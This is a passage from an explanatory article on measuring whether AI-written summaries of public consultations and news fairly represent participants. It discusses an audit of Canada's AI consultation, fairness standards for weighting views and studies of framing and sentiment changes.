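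Low scores were much more common in some groups of responses than in others. Mahajan used an algorithm to group similar responses into nine clusters for education and seven for trust, and GPT-4o-mini named each cluster based on its ten most typical responses. On trust, 88.1% of the 193 people in a cluster named "Distrust in technology and oversight" scored below the cut-off. On education, 78.6% of 173 critics of educational technology and 40.3% of 387 opponents of AI in society scored below it, but none of the 335 people in a cluster about workforce skills did. Studies that use human ratings have found similar patterns. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found that model-written summaries tend to under-represent minority stances.

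Some clustering of low scores was bound to happen, because the clusters and the coverage scores come from the same embeddings. If a cluster lies far from all six sentences, its members will score low together, and any six-sentence summary will be far from some responses. A useful further test would be to check which clusters the random summaries miss. If they also miss the people who distrust technology, those responses are probably unlike everyone else's. The omission is specific to the official summary if the random ones miss different clusters each time.

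"Dissent" also only partly describes the low-scoring clusters. In education, about 397 of the 421 people below the cut-off belong to the two critical clusters or to a third about holistic education and community engagement. The other six clusters account for only about 24. One of those six consists of 304 people whom GPT-4o-mini labelled as sceptical of AI in education, so at least 92% of these sceptics met the cut-off. On trust, about half of a cluster that favoured regulation fell below the cut-off, although the summary recommends regulation. Coverage seems to depend at least as much on whether people wrote about the summary's subjects as on which side they took.

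A separate passage in ISED's full report does describe a division between optimism and scepticism, but it gives no numbers. BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation* counted keywords and found words about economic benefits in 35.6% of entries and words about harms in 34.6%. Keywords are a crude measure, since someone can use the word "ethical" while praising AI, but the count suggests that worries about AI were not a fringe concern.

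### Short, unusual and hesitant responses

Mahajan also examined whether the way people write affects their coverage. Responses in the shortest fifth scored 0.039 lower on education and 0.037 lower on trust, after adjustment for other features of the text. Assertive words such as "must" and "essential" raised coverage by 0.023 on education and 0.025 on trust. Hedges such as "perhaps" also raised it, by 0.003 on education and 0.014 on trust, which Mahajan had not expected.

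Unusual responses (those far from the centre of their own cluster) lost 0.010 and 0.006. In a separate regression, unusualness was the strongest predictor of coverage. A one-standard-deviation increase lowered coverage by 0.083 on education and 0.070 on trust.

The direction of these effects is plausible, but their sizes are unreliable. The estimate for short responses also adjusts for word count, which leaves hardly any long responses that can be fairly compared with the short ones. The other three estimates have the same problem, which may be why the penalty for unusual responses is so much smaller in them than in the regression. Mahajan calls the effects structural rather than strictly causal, because education or policy expertise could shape both how people write and how well a summary represents them. An unusual response is also, by definition, far from most texts, so it is likely to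 be far from official sentences too.

Even so, a penalty for brevity would be worrying if it held up. "Keep it out of schools" is a complete opinion, and people with less time or less practice at writing are more likely to state their opinions that briefly.

The same people tended to score low on both topics. Of the 2,392 who answered both sets of questions, 154 fell below both cut-offs, compared with about 54 expected by chance. Mahajan takes this as a sign that some citizens may be "structurally invisible" to AI summaries because of how they write. Their opinions could explain the overlap equally well, since someone who rejects AI in schools will probably also reject it in government.

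### Concepts kept, softened and reversed

To see which ideas the summaries kept, Mahajan used software that picks out characteristic phrases. It found 2,272 different phrases in the education responses and 2,265 in the trust responses, and it took 30 from each summary. Concept precision is the share of the summary's phrases that also occur among the participants' phrases, and concept recall is the share of the participants' phrases that also occur in the summary.

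| Topic | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 76.7% | 13.2% |
| Trust | 83.3% | 18.2% |

An honest short summary should have precision near 100% and low recall, like the fair summary of the bus-lane comments, which contained nothing unsupported but left out the quieter street and the medicine. Mahajan argues that a fair summary would have roughly equal precision and recall, and calls the imbalance "inconsistent with good-faith compression." This argument fails because recall has to be low when six sentences summarize more than two thousand responses. For precision to be equally low, about 87% of the concepts in the education summary would have to be ones that no participant raised.

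The matching also makes the recall figures hard to interpret. If each of the 30 summary phrases could match only one participant phrase, recall could not exceed 1.3%. It reaches 13.2% because one summary phrase can match many similar participant phrases. The software can also lower recall by missing synonyms, because it compares word stems and so would not match "kids" with "children". To find out whether 13.2% is low, a tester would need to compare it with the recall of other six-sentence summaries of the same responses.

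GPT-4o-mini then compared 20 matched concepts on each topic with what participants had written. It rated 15 of the 20 on each topic as keeping their meaning. The summaries softened the other five on education, and on trust they softened four and made one more abstract. Most of the softened concepts were about urgency, opposition or risk. The sample is small, but a department might prefer to see these kinds of concepts softened.

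The model also compared the stance of each education sentence with the ten closest responses. It classified one sentence as aligned, four as more neutral than the responses, and one as reversed. The supposedly reversed sentence reads: "Critical thinking, ethical reasoning and interdisciplinary skills were emphasized over narrow technical training." According to Mahajan, the closest participants wanted the humanities and critical thinking to replace AI-focused training. Both versions prefer critical thinking to technical training, but the participants were more radical, so most readers would call the change softening rather than reversal.

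Mahajan reports a kappa of 0.764 for the stance labels and 0.768 for the softening labels on education, but these measure agreement between five runs of the same model, which can make the same mistake each time. On trust, the stance labels differed so often between runs that Mahajan left those results out of the main analysis.

The audit also checked for additions. GPT-4o-mini labelled three of the six education sentences and one of the six trust sentences as "inferred", meaning plausible but not directly stated by participants. One of the inferred education sentences is "Public infrastructure must ensure equitable access to these opportunities." ISED had asked people how to ensure equitable access to AI literacy, so the sentence may reflect their answers, or the drafters may have repeated the question. The inferred trust sentence is the one about strong scepticism and demands for strict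 regulation. That label is hard to reconcile with the audit's own clusters, three of which are named "Rejection", "Scepticism" and "Distrust" and have 929 members in total.

### What the audit can't attribute to AI

Mahajan attributes the gap to "a structural property of neural summarization." The audit can't establish that, because it has no summary written without AI for comparison. ISED's system involved four language models and survey software, staff reviewed its output, and drafters reworked it. Critics could have been left out at any of these stages. Civil servants working without AI might have left out just as many, and Mahajan notes that government consultations have a history of favouring existing policy.

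Summary length also affects coverage. Each person's coverage score depends only on the closest sentence in the summary, so adding a sentence can never lower it. A twelve-sentence summary from the same system would probably have covered more people, so some of the apparent bias may come from the choice to write six sentences.

A controlled test would give the same responses to several models and to a team of people without AI, and ask each for six sentences. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of AI search on Reddit, tracks which communities the system finds, which posts and comments it selects, and how it rewrites them. With records from inside the Canadian system, a similar study could show whether the critics disappeared during sorting, drafting or human review. BetaKit reports that ISED didn't disclose its prompts or how it measured success in sorting, so outsiders can't yet do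 such a study.

Mahajan has released a tool, the Co-creation Provenance Lab, that shows officials the low-scoring responses and lost concepts while they revise a draft. It could be very useful for finding comments to read. Using the coverage score as a target would be risky, since an official could raise it by pasting in a few typical quotations, much as the random participants did.

### Same subject, opposite opinion

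Mahajan defends the measure mainly with robustness checks. Two other embedding models ranked participants in a similar order, with rank correlations between 0.665 and 0.857. They agreed with the main model on whether a participant was excluded in 86.1% to 91.1% of cases. Two models that each excluded a random 16% of participants would agree in 73% of cases, so the kappa is only about 0.5 to 0.7. The findings about clusters are fairly solid, because the same clusters did worst under all three models and when Mahajan changed the cut-off, but the measure does not reliably show whether any one person was excluded.

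These checks can't reveal a weakness that all embedding models share. Mahajan acknowledges one such weakness, which is that a low score may mean either that the summary ignored a comment or that it reported the comment in more general terms. If someone writes that AI will destroy the teaching profession, and the summary mentions "concerns about job displacement", the similarity will be moderate even though the summary covers the point. Mahajan therefore treats a low score as a reason to investigate, not as proof of exclusion.

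High scores can also mislead. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (Sparacino, Toni and Dejl, 2026) tested how well embedding models find arguments for or against a claim. Even with the best of the three models, 39.7% of the results in one test were about the right claim but took the wrong side. Further training cut this to 2% on similar data, but the model then returned more arguments about the wrong subject. "Keep AI out of our schools" could therefore score well against a sentence that recommends AI teaching in schools. This may be why nearly all the education sceptics passed. The audit may count some people as covered when the summary mentions their subject but leaves out their opinion.

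*Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, August 2026), an audit of US rulemaking, shows how badly a similarity threshold can fail. It examines whether public comments change the EPA's rules. Fan and Yao split 29 proposed rules into 12,243 obligations, such as deadlines and reporting duties, and used a language model to match these with comments from a pool of 70,075. They compared each obligation with the final rule by cosine similarity. They counted a score of at least 0.95 as unchanged, 0.85 to 0.95 as an editorial change, 0.55 to 0.85 as a substantive change, and anything lower as an obligation the agency had dropped.

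Fan and Yao then labelled 150 pairs themselves, without seeing the scores. They agreed with each other on whether a change was editorial or substantive with a kappa of 0.816, but the cosine classifier agreed with their final labels at only 0.137. It recognised barely half of the substantive changes, and after correction the number of editorial changes in their main comparison fell from 58 to 15. Changing one number in a deadline leaves the wording nearly intact but can change what a company has to do. Adeola found the same weakness in a test with 8,327 passages. In 99.58% of cases, the unmodified embedding model rated a near-copy with one false fact as closer to the original than an accurate paraphrase.

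The 0.137 doesn't apply to Canada, because comparing two drafts of a rule is a different task from comparing a comment with a summary. But having people check the labels on either side of a threshold would also be useful there. Mahajan had two reviewers label 200 responses to set the filter for off-topic text, but the audit reports no similar check of the exclusion cut-off.

Fan and Yao's findings about the comments themselves were mixed. The agency revised 69.0% of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5% of the rest. Within the same rulemaking, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. Opposition did not lead to more revisions than support did. Commenters addressed only 5.6% of the obligations, but that figure may be too low because the matching model was given only pairs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.3. This cutoff could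 have excluded relevant comments that used very different words.

### Alternatives to similarity

The matching model did much better than the cosine classifier. It agreed with each researcher at a kappa of 0.82 on whether a comment addressed an obligation. A tester could similarly use a language model to judge whether any sentence in a summary conveys a given comment. This is affordable for a few thousand comments, and a person can check a sample of the answers.

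An entailment model is another option. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization*, split a summary into simple statements and estimate the probability that a document implies each one. A document's coverage is the average:

$$p(d_i, S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j} p(d_i \Rightarrow s_j)$$

Here $|S|$ is the number of statements, and $p(d_i \Rightarrow s_j)$ is the probability that document $i$ implies statement $j$. This handles both problems with cosine similarity. A general sentence can still cover a specific comment, because "AI will destroy the teaching profession" implies that AI threatens jobs. And "keep AI out of our schools" doesn't imply that schools should teach AI. The tester has to remove phrases like "many respondents" first, because no single comment can imply anything about many people.

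Li and colleagues used this measure to compare how well 13 language models covered different groups, such as positive and negative reviews or left- and right-leaning news. They also included a baseline of sentences taken at random from the documents. No model treated the groups more evenly than the random sentences did on any of five datasets, and only one matched them. This resembles the Canadian result and doesn't depend on cosine similarity, though the models are now old. The random sentences may also have had an advantage, because specific sentences follow from few documents, which keeps coverage low for every group and the differences between groups small.

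Karkehabadi and colleagues change the source instead. If a wheelchair user comments that they can't collect medicine without the parking bay by the pharmacy, the tester replaces "medicine" with "groceries" and measures how much this lowers the probability a language model assigns to the existing summary. The probability should drop if the summary mentions the medicine and change little if it doesn't. With results averaged over several replacements, this method scored between 0.76 and 0.83 on the test where the other checkers reached at most 0.64. But the probabilities also shifted when the researchers reworded the fact without changing its meaning, and after correction for that, a version with a single replacement scored only 0.59 to 0.62. The tester also has to choose which fact to follow, so the method can only confirm omissions that someone thought to look for.

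## How much weight each view receives

Suppose a town asks what to do with an old car park and gets 100 comments. Seventy people want a garden there, twenty want to keep the parking, and ten want housing. The council has room for a summary of five sentences. Under the three main standards of fair weight, the groups would get:

| Standard | Garden (70) | Parking (20) | Housing (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
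| Equal space for each side | 1⅔ sentences | 1⅔ sentences | 1⅔ sentences |
| Space in proportion to numbers | 3½ sentences | 1 sentence | ½ sentence |
| A place for every group above a certain size | At least 1 sentence | At least 1 sentence | No guarantee |

A tester has to choose a standard before measuring, because the same summary can pass one and fail another. *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives* (2023) names two standards, equal fairness and ratio fairness, and also lets users set any other target.

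### Equal space and proportional space

Equal space suits a reader who wants to understand the arguments, because an idea held by ten people takes about as many words to explain as one held by seventy. Dash, Shandilya and colleagues (2018), in *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content*, base equal space on the principle that groups whose contributions are equally good deserve equal exposure. Equal space also suits a consultation because the comments come from whoever chose to respond, so the numbers are a poor guide to what the whole town thinks.

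But giving each side equal space makes a view held by ten people look as common as one held by seventy. It also gives a lot of power to whoever lists the sides. If the tester splits the parking group into shopkeepers and drivers, there are four sides instead of three, and the parking group's share of the summary rises from a third to a half.

Under proportional space, the parking group gets a fifth of the summary however the tester divides it. But a small group's share of a short summary can be less than a sentence. Dash and colleagues also describe a looser rule, borrowed from US employment policy, under which each group's selection rate must be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. They applied it to algorithms that summarise a large set of tweets by picking 50 of them. From tweets about an allergy drug, one algorithm picked 35 of the 2,505 by women (1.40%) and 15 of the 1,532 by men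 (0.98%). The men's rate was 70% of the women's, so the summary failed. Even this looser rule would require nine sentences for the car park, split six, two and one.

Li and colleagues object to proportional space for another reason, which is that people repeat each other. If all seventy garden supporters give the same reason, a proportional summary has to state it three times. A language model can instead write "most commenters" and convey the numbers in two words. Li and colleagues therefore measure whether a comment's coverage depends on which group it comes from:

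$$EC = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} |p - p_k|$$

Here $K$ is the number of groups, $p_k$ is the average coverage of the comments in group $k$ according to an entailment model, and $p$ is the average over all comments. This measure is called Equal Coverage, and 0 is the best score. Suppose each garden or parking comment implies two of the summary's five sentences, and each housing comment implies one. Coverage is then 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 for the three groups and 0.38 overall, so $EC$ is (0.02 + 0.02 + 0.18)/3, or about 0.07. Most of that comes from the housing group, even though the group is small.

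Li and colleagues tested which standard people prefer, using 25 summaries of product reviews on which Equal Coverage and a proportional measure disagreed. Crowd workers' judgments of fairness fitted Equal Coverage better in 17 cases and the proportional measure better in 8. This is modest support for Equal Coverage, since each summary covered only eight short reviews and the workers judged only whether it leaned positive or negative. Equal Coverage also doesn't test whether a summary that says "most" is correct.

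A single summary's score can't show whether a model consistently favours one side, so Li and colleagues averaged the differences over many summaries to let errors in opposite directions cancel out. Most of the 13 models they tested covered negative product reviews better than positive ones. All 13 favoured left-leaning tweets, but most favoured right-leaning news articles. A bias found in one kind of text may therefore be absent or reversed in another.

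### A guaranteed place

The third standard comes from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Aziz, Brill and colleagues (2014), in *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting*, defined it for electing committees, but sentences can take the place of candidates. If $n$ people share $k$ places, a group of $n/k$ people is large enough to deserve one. Justified representation means that no such group, if its members all accept some item, may end up with nothing that any of them accepts. Formally, there must be no group $S$ for which

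$$|S| \ge \frac{n}{k}, \qquad \bigcap_{i \in S} A_i \neq \emptyset \qquad \text{and} \qquad A_i \cap W = \emptyset \ \text{ for every } i \in S$$

Here $A_i$ is the set of sentences that person $i$ accepts as stating their view, and $W$ is the set of sentences in the summary.

For the car park, $n/k$ is 100/5 = 20. Suppose each group has sentences that all its members accept and that nobody outside the group does. The parking group has exactly 20 members, so the summary must include a sentence for it. The housing group has only ten, so the summary may leave it out. The rule would guarantee the housing group a sentence only if the summary grew to ten sentences. Choosing the five most popular sentences would break the rule, because the garden supporters' sentences could fill all five places. Aziz and colleagues point out that even a 51% majority can take every place this way.

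Justified representation can always be satisfied. One way is to pick the sentence that the most people accept, set those people aside, and repeat with everyone who is left. Suppose that after five picks, 20 people who shared an acceptable sentence still accepted none of the chosen ones. Their sentence was available every time, so each pick must have satisfied at least 20 new people. The five picks would then have covered all 100 people, so no such group can remain. In the car park example, this method picks a garden sentence, then a parking sentence, then a housing sentence. The rule didn't require a place for the housing group, and two places are still free.

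One person's views can void this guarantee, though. If one parking supporter also accepts the garden sentence, only 19 people are left without a sentence they accept, and the summary may leave them out. The rule also gives large groups little protection. A summary with one garden sentence and four parking sentences would pass.

*Proportional Representation in Approval-based Committee Voting and Beyond* (2018) sets out a stricter version for large groups. If at least $\ell n/k$ people all accept the same $\ell$ items, at least $\ell$ of the chosen items must each be accepted by somebody in the group. Here $n/k$ is 20, so the garden group, with 70 people, can claim three sentences if its members agree on three. The parking group can claim one, and the rule doesn't assign the fifth to either group.

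Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, applied these ideas to a case much like the car park, condensing the free-text opinions of 100 people into five statements. They also introduced balanced justified representation, which matches each person to one statement and gives every statement about the same number of people. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, extended this to statements of different lengths. In their example, nine people hold one view and one person holds the opposite. One short sentence for each view satisfies the unbalanced rule but makes the views look equally common. The balanced rule reserves nine tenths of the space for the view held by nine people.

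In effect, each person is entitled to an equal share of the words. If the car park summary is 100 words long, each commenter is entitled to one word, and the ten housing supporters are together entitled to a ten-word sentence. So a small group's right to appear can depend on whether the tester counts sentences or words.

### When a campaign supplies the numbers

In June 2025, the board that regulates air quality for 17 million people in and around Los Angeles voted 7–5 against rules to phase out gas appliances. It had received more than 20,000 comments opposing them, Canary Media reports, while most items on its agenda draw fewer than ten. A Los Angeles Times investigation, republished by Government Technology, reported that the comments came through CiviClick, which sells an AI-powered platform for advocacy campaigns. The agency contacted about 175 of the people listed as senders. Five replied,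 and three of them said they had not sent a comment, according to Planning Magazine. Five replies are too few to estimate how many comments were fake, and the agency did not establish that AI had written them.

Proportional space would give such a campaign almost the entire summary. Justified representation has a less obvious weakness, because every extra comment raises the size a group needs to be guaranteed representation. If a campaign sends the town 100 copies of a letter in favour of the garden, $n/k$ rises from 20 to 40, and the parking group loses its guarantee although it still has 20 members. Equal space is least affected by large numbers of comments, but a campaign can still gain a share by inventing a new side.

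Counting identical letters once removes the copies, but it also undercounts real people who signed a letter because they agreed with it, and it fails if a language model words each message differently. The Los Angeles agency is considering a system to verify that a human sent each comment. A tester can also calculate the target weights with and without the suspected campaign to see how much they change. The summary could describe the campaign in a separate sentence that gives the number of messages and the platform they came through. Campaigns are less of a problem for an agency that treats comments as evidence instead of votes, as the EPA does.

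### Slates written by models

Some AI intermediaries, such as the Habermas Machine, look for a single statement that everyone can endorse. A slate instead contains several statements or questions, so people who disagree can each have their own.

Boehmer and colleagues built a system that writes slates with GPT-4o. The system groups people with similar opinions, drafts statements for them, and predicts how much each person would agree with each draft. A statement enters the slate once its supporters' combined share of the word limit covers its length. The system then sets those people aside and continues with the rest, gradually accepting weaker agreement. Boehmer and colleagues compared this with asking GPT-4o directly for a proportional slate. To score a slate, they sampled alternative statements and counted violations, which are alternatives that would have made a group clearly happier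 and that the group's combined share of words could cover.

| Source texts | Full system | GPT-4o, given the texts | GPT-4o, not given the texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 birth control reviews, all ratings | 19% | 65% | 68% |
| 80 birth control reviews, extreme and middle ratings | 14% | 36% | 41% |
| 80 reviews of an obesity drug | 10% | 39% | 19% |
| 41 comments on improving Bowling Green, Kentucky | 5% | 13% | 32% |

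Asking a model to be proportional was not enough. On the obesity drug, GPT-4o even did better when it wasn't given the reviews. But GPT-4o is an old model, and the scores are based on its own guesses about how satisfied each person would be, because no reviewer or resident rated the slates.

De, Gelauff and colleagues (2025), in *Question the Questions*, a team that includes Procaccia, audited real slates from 12 sessions of deliberative polls. In these events, members of the public discuss an issue in small groups and propose questions for a panel of experts. The panel has time for only some of the questions, so each one it hears stands in for the people who wanted to ask something similar. The audit calculates

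$$\alpha = \frac{c\,k}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of participants, $k$ is the number of questions on the slate, and $c$ is the size of the largest group that the slate fails. The slate fails a group if some participant's unused question would suit every member better than any question on the slate suits any of them. Lower values of $\alpha$ are better, and a value above 1 means that the slate violates justified representation. In one session, 57 people shared eight questions, so a group needed at least 57/8, or about 7.1, people to be entitled to a question. The largest group that the moderator's slate failed had six people, so $\alpha$ was 6 × 8/57 = 0.84 and the slate passed.

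The moderators' slates violated justified representation in six of the 12 sessions. Three of those six came very close to satisfying it, with $\alpha$ below 1.05. In the worst session, about 60 people would have been better served by the same unused question, although a group of 27 was large enough to deserve a question on the slate.

De and colleagues had GPT-4o write 100 slates for each session. The average $\alpha$ of these slates was better than the moderator's in ten sessions, but in three sessions it was still above 1. The researchers also used an optimisation program to find the best possible slate of participants' own questions. The best of the 100 GPT-4o slates beat that slate in three sessions, tied in three and lost in six, including all four with more than 100 people. Organisers can therefore often get good representation without rewriting anyone's question, and participants may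 find it easier to trust a slate in their own words.

The audit infers which questions participants preferred from the cosine similarity between each person's own question and the alternatives, rather than from asking them. The embeddings were fairly good at recognising duplicate questions in a separate dataset (an AUROC of about 0.87), but someone who asked about the cost of a reform might still have cared more about a different question. The optimisation program and the choice of the best GPT-4o slate used the same scores as the audit, which gave both an advantage over the moderators. The average GPT-4o slate is the fairer comparison because it had no such advantage.

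The audit also does not account for the order of the questions, although readers and panels may pay more attention to what comes first. *Rules Before Oracles* (2026) evaluates slates of arguments by how many of the participants' reasons they cover, how early they cover them, and how much of the participants' support they capture. It finds that any of these measures can be misleading when used alone.

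### Political balance in news summaries

Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, tested weight in ordinary summaries. Their dataset, FairNews, has 742 news articles about 181 events, and left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets all covered each event. They had 13 open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families summarise the articles on each event, and scored the results on five metrics:

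- Neutralisation is the share of the summary's sentences that have a neutral tone.
- Equal fairness is the gap between the largest and smallest shares when a classifier labels each sentence left, centre or right.
- Ratio fairness is the Wasserstein distance between the political mix of the articles and that of the summary.
- Entity coverage is the share of the people, organisations and places named in the articles that the summary also names.
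- Entity sentiment similarity is the Wasserstein distance between the articles' tone towards the two most frequently named entities and the summary's tone towards them.

Suppose the articles are a third left, a third centre and a third right, and the summary is 15% left, 20% centre and 65% right. The equal fairness gap is 0.65 − 0.15 = 0.50. Turning the articles' mix into the summary's requires moving 0.18 from left to centre and 0.32 from centre to right, so the Wasserstein distance is also 0.50.

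Huang and colleagues conclude that mid-sized models usually offer the best balance:

| Metric | Gemma 12B | Gemma 27B | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutralisation (higher is better) | 0.489 | 0.452 | 0.441 | 0.417 | 0.411 | 0.533 |
| Equal fairness (lower is better) | 0.481 | 0.578 | 0.590 | 0.613 | 0.553 | 0.496 |
| Ratio fairness (lower is better) | 0.540 | 0.517 | 0.413 | 0.420 | 0.470 | 0.589 |
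| Entity coverage (higher is better) | 0.103 | 0.091 | 0.082 | 0.067 | 0.093 | 0.080 |
| Entity sentiment (lower is better) | 0.287 | 0.296 | 0.287 | 0.309 | 0.282 | 0.297 |

The mid-sized model did better than the largest on four of the five metrics for Gemma, all five for Llama and three for Qwen, though many of the differences are tiny. Li and colleagues, using Equal Coverage, found that larger models were generally fairer in most of the families they tested. Given these mixed results, size is a poor guide to fairness. Neither study tested the commercial models released in 2026.

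The choice of fairness standard mattered as much as the choice of model. Gemma 12B and Qwen 72B had the best equal fairness and the worst ratio fairness in their families. When the articles lean one way, a summary can't both match their mix of views and give each side the same space.

Even with equal numbers of left, centre and right articles, only 4% to 22% of the summaries' content was labelled centrist. This may partly reflect the measurement, because Huang and colleagues labelled the articles by outlet but used a classifier to label the summaries. If the classifier rarely labels text as centrist, every summary will seem to lack centrist content. Running the classifier on the original articles would show how much of the gap comes from the models.

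The outlet labels also limit what the study can show about people. One article may quote several speakers who disagree, so the study doesn't directly show that models would treat individual speakers the way they treat outlets. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* provides more direct evidence. Every model it tested represented people less well if they said their opinion differed from that of most Americans.

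Huang and colleagues also tried to make the mid-sized models fairer with four prompts. Step-by-step guidelines for covering several viewpoints gave the most consistent improvement. Telling the model to avoid bias, giving it an unbiased persona, or listing each outlet's leaning helped some models on some metrics and made others worse. In all three families, the prompts led models to name fewer of the people and organisations in the articles. They also had the largest model in each family choose the fairest of the family's summaries. This improved equal fairness for Llama, changed little for Qwen, and made Gemma worse on most metrics.

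None of these methods improved the tone towards named people and organisations by much. In one example, the articles were neutral in 95% of their references to Robert Mueller, who led the investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 US election, but the summary was negative in 67% of its references to him, with phrases such as "aggressive tactics".

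## Changes in framing and tone

Suppose a resident writes to a council: "You closed the library in March, and my son now does his homework in a café." An AI intermediary could pass this on in at least three ways:

| Frame | Summary |
|---|---|
| Hardship | Since the council closed the library in March, one resident's son has had to make do with a café for homework. |
| Adjustment | One resident's son has switched to a café for homework since the council closed the library in March. |
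| Blame | By closing the library in March, the council drove one resident's son to do his homework in a café. |

All three versions mention the council, the library, the month, the son and the café. A councillor who reads the first may look for a room with desks. The second suggests that the family has managed, and the third suggests that the council owes them an explanation. A strict entailment check might flag "make do" or "drove". "Switched" would pass almost any fact-check, although it makes the closure sound harmless.

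### Counting framed summaries

*Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) measured how often news summaries are framed, meaning that they present the event through an identifiable interpretive lens, for instance by using evaluative wording, assigning responsibility or stressing one aspect. In the study, 27 systems, from small models such as BART to GPT-4 and Claude, produced 15,499 summaries of BBC articles. The articles come from XSum, a dataset that pairs each article with a one-sentence summary by a person. In one example, the human summary reports a study's finding that burgers and sausages on sale in South Africa contained donkey, water buffalo and goat meat, while the system's summary describes the country as "hit by a growing scandal".

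A jury of three models (GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo) voted on whether each summary was framed, and the majority decided the label. An expert in framing analysis also labelled 320 randomly chosen summaries and settled uncertain cases with a second expert. The jury's labels agreed with the experts' at a kappa of 0.616. The experts saw framing in 77.8% of the summaries the jury labelled framed and 16.3% of those it labelled not framed.

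Pastorino and Moosavi use these two percentages to correct the jury's count. Each summary scores 0.778 if the jury called it framed and 0.163 if not, and a system's calibrated framing rate is its average score. If $r$ is the share of a system's summaries that the jury calls framed, then

$$FR = 0.778r + 0.163(1 - r) = 0.163 + 0.615r$$

The rate ranges from 16.3% when $r$ is 0 to 77.8% when $r$ is 1, so even a system that never framed anything would score at least 16.3%. A higher $r$ always gives a higher rate, so the formula can't change the order of the systems. Pastorino and Moosavi nevertheless report minor differences between the calibrated and uncalibrated rankings, which this formula doesn't explain.

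The correction is right on average for the 320 summaries, but it can be far off for a system that frames much more or much less often than average. Suppose the jury flags 80% of framed summaries and 18% of the others, which roughly fits the published agreement. A system that frames 20% of its summaries would then get a calibrated rate of 35%, and one that frames 70% would get 54%, so a real gap of 50 points would appear as 19. The calibrated rates are therefore better for ranking systems than for estimating how often each one frames the news.

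People also frame the news when they summarize it, at a calibrated rate of 31% on health and science and about 53% on politics. Larger models such as GPT-4, Claude and Llama often exceeded these rates, and on politics nearly all the most capable ones did. Smaller models often scored below them, but partly because their summaries were too poor to convey a frame. Within the same family, larger models framed slightly less (a correlation of −0.44), so size alone doesn't explain the pattern. Further training on XSum's human summaries lowered the rate by 8 to 19 points.

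Length may explain some of these differences. Framed texts averaged 147 words and unframed texts 83, while each human summary was a single sentence. A longer summary has more room for framing, but the correlation between length and framing was only 0.19.

The bigger problem for testing an AI intermediary is that the jury labels the summary without comparing it with the source. *Frame In, Frame Out* therefore measures whether a summary contains framing, not whether the summary changed the framing. A summary that passes on a resident's blame of the council counts as framed, while one that drops the blame and says that the son "switched" to a café may count as unframed. In a consultation full of strong opinions, the system with the lowest framing rate could be the one that changed the comments most.

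### Comparing the summary with its source

Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, did label both texts. In July 2025 they published a test on 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews from NPR and CNN. GPT-4o-mini labelled each source and each summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the framing-change rate is

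$$\text{framing-change rate} = \frac{\text{pairs whose two labels differ}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Adding up the published changes by direction gives this table:

| Texts | Model | Changed | Became neutral | Stopped being neutral | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | 11.3% | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| Reviews | Llama 3.2 3B | 14.9% | 9.9% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Reviews | Llama 3 8B | 14.5% | 9.5% | 2.9% | 2.1% |
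| Reviews | Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 28.1% | 2.4% | 4.0% |
| Interviews | GPT-3.5-turbo | 24.8% | 13.1% | 11.5% | 0.2% |
| Interviews | Llama 3.2 3B | 22.1% | 12.2% | 9.7% | 0.2% |
| Interviews | Llama 3 8B | 21.9% | 11.2% | 10.6% | 0.1% |
| Interviews | Phi-3-mini | 26.2% | 15.5% | 9.9% | 0.8% |

In the reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral. In the interviews, most changes were between negative and neutral, in both directions.

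These labels capture sentiment, which is only part of framing. They might miss a change from hardship to blame in the library example, because both versions are negative.

Labelling errors could also produce many of the apparent changes. GPT-4o-mini's labels matched the star ratings of 92% of 500 reviews. If it made independent errors on 8% of sources and 8% of summaries, about 15% of pairs would have different labels even if no summary changed the tone. The real effect is probably smaller, because reviews that are hard to label tend to have summaries that are hard to label too. In one published example, the reviewer is disappointed with a tablet and is returning it. The judge labelled the review neutral and the summary negative, though most readers would probably call both negative.

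Random errors should change about as many labels in one direction as the other, so the direction of the changes is more informative than the total. With GPT-3.5-turbo, 11.3% of the reviews became neutral when summarized and only 3.1% stopped being neutral, which suggests that the model, rather than random error, made the reviews more neutral. With Llama 3 8B, the interviews changed almost equally in both directions, so errors could account for much of the change. This matters because interviews are the closest of these texts to official testimony.

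Alessa and colleagues found that telling models to preserve the sentiment and avoid framing bias helped little. Llama 3 8B's rate of framing changes on interviews fell only from 21.9% to 21.0%. With a similar instruction, Llama 3.2 3B's rate on reviews rose from 14.9% to 24.0%.

The study has no human-written summaries for comparison, so it doesn't show whether 22% is high. MediaSum, the dataset that supplied the interviews, includes summaries by people, and running the same judge on those would give a baseline. *Frame In, Frame Out* has human summaries but doesn't compare them with the articles. The nearest available comparison is from editing, in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), which compares essays before and after revision. People who revised the essays typically changed the amount of emotional wording by less than 5%, while language models increased positive wording by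 37% to 54% and negative wording by 24% to 38%. Models can therefore add emotional wording when they edit, even if they tend to remove it when they summarise.

### Effects on readers

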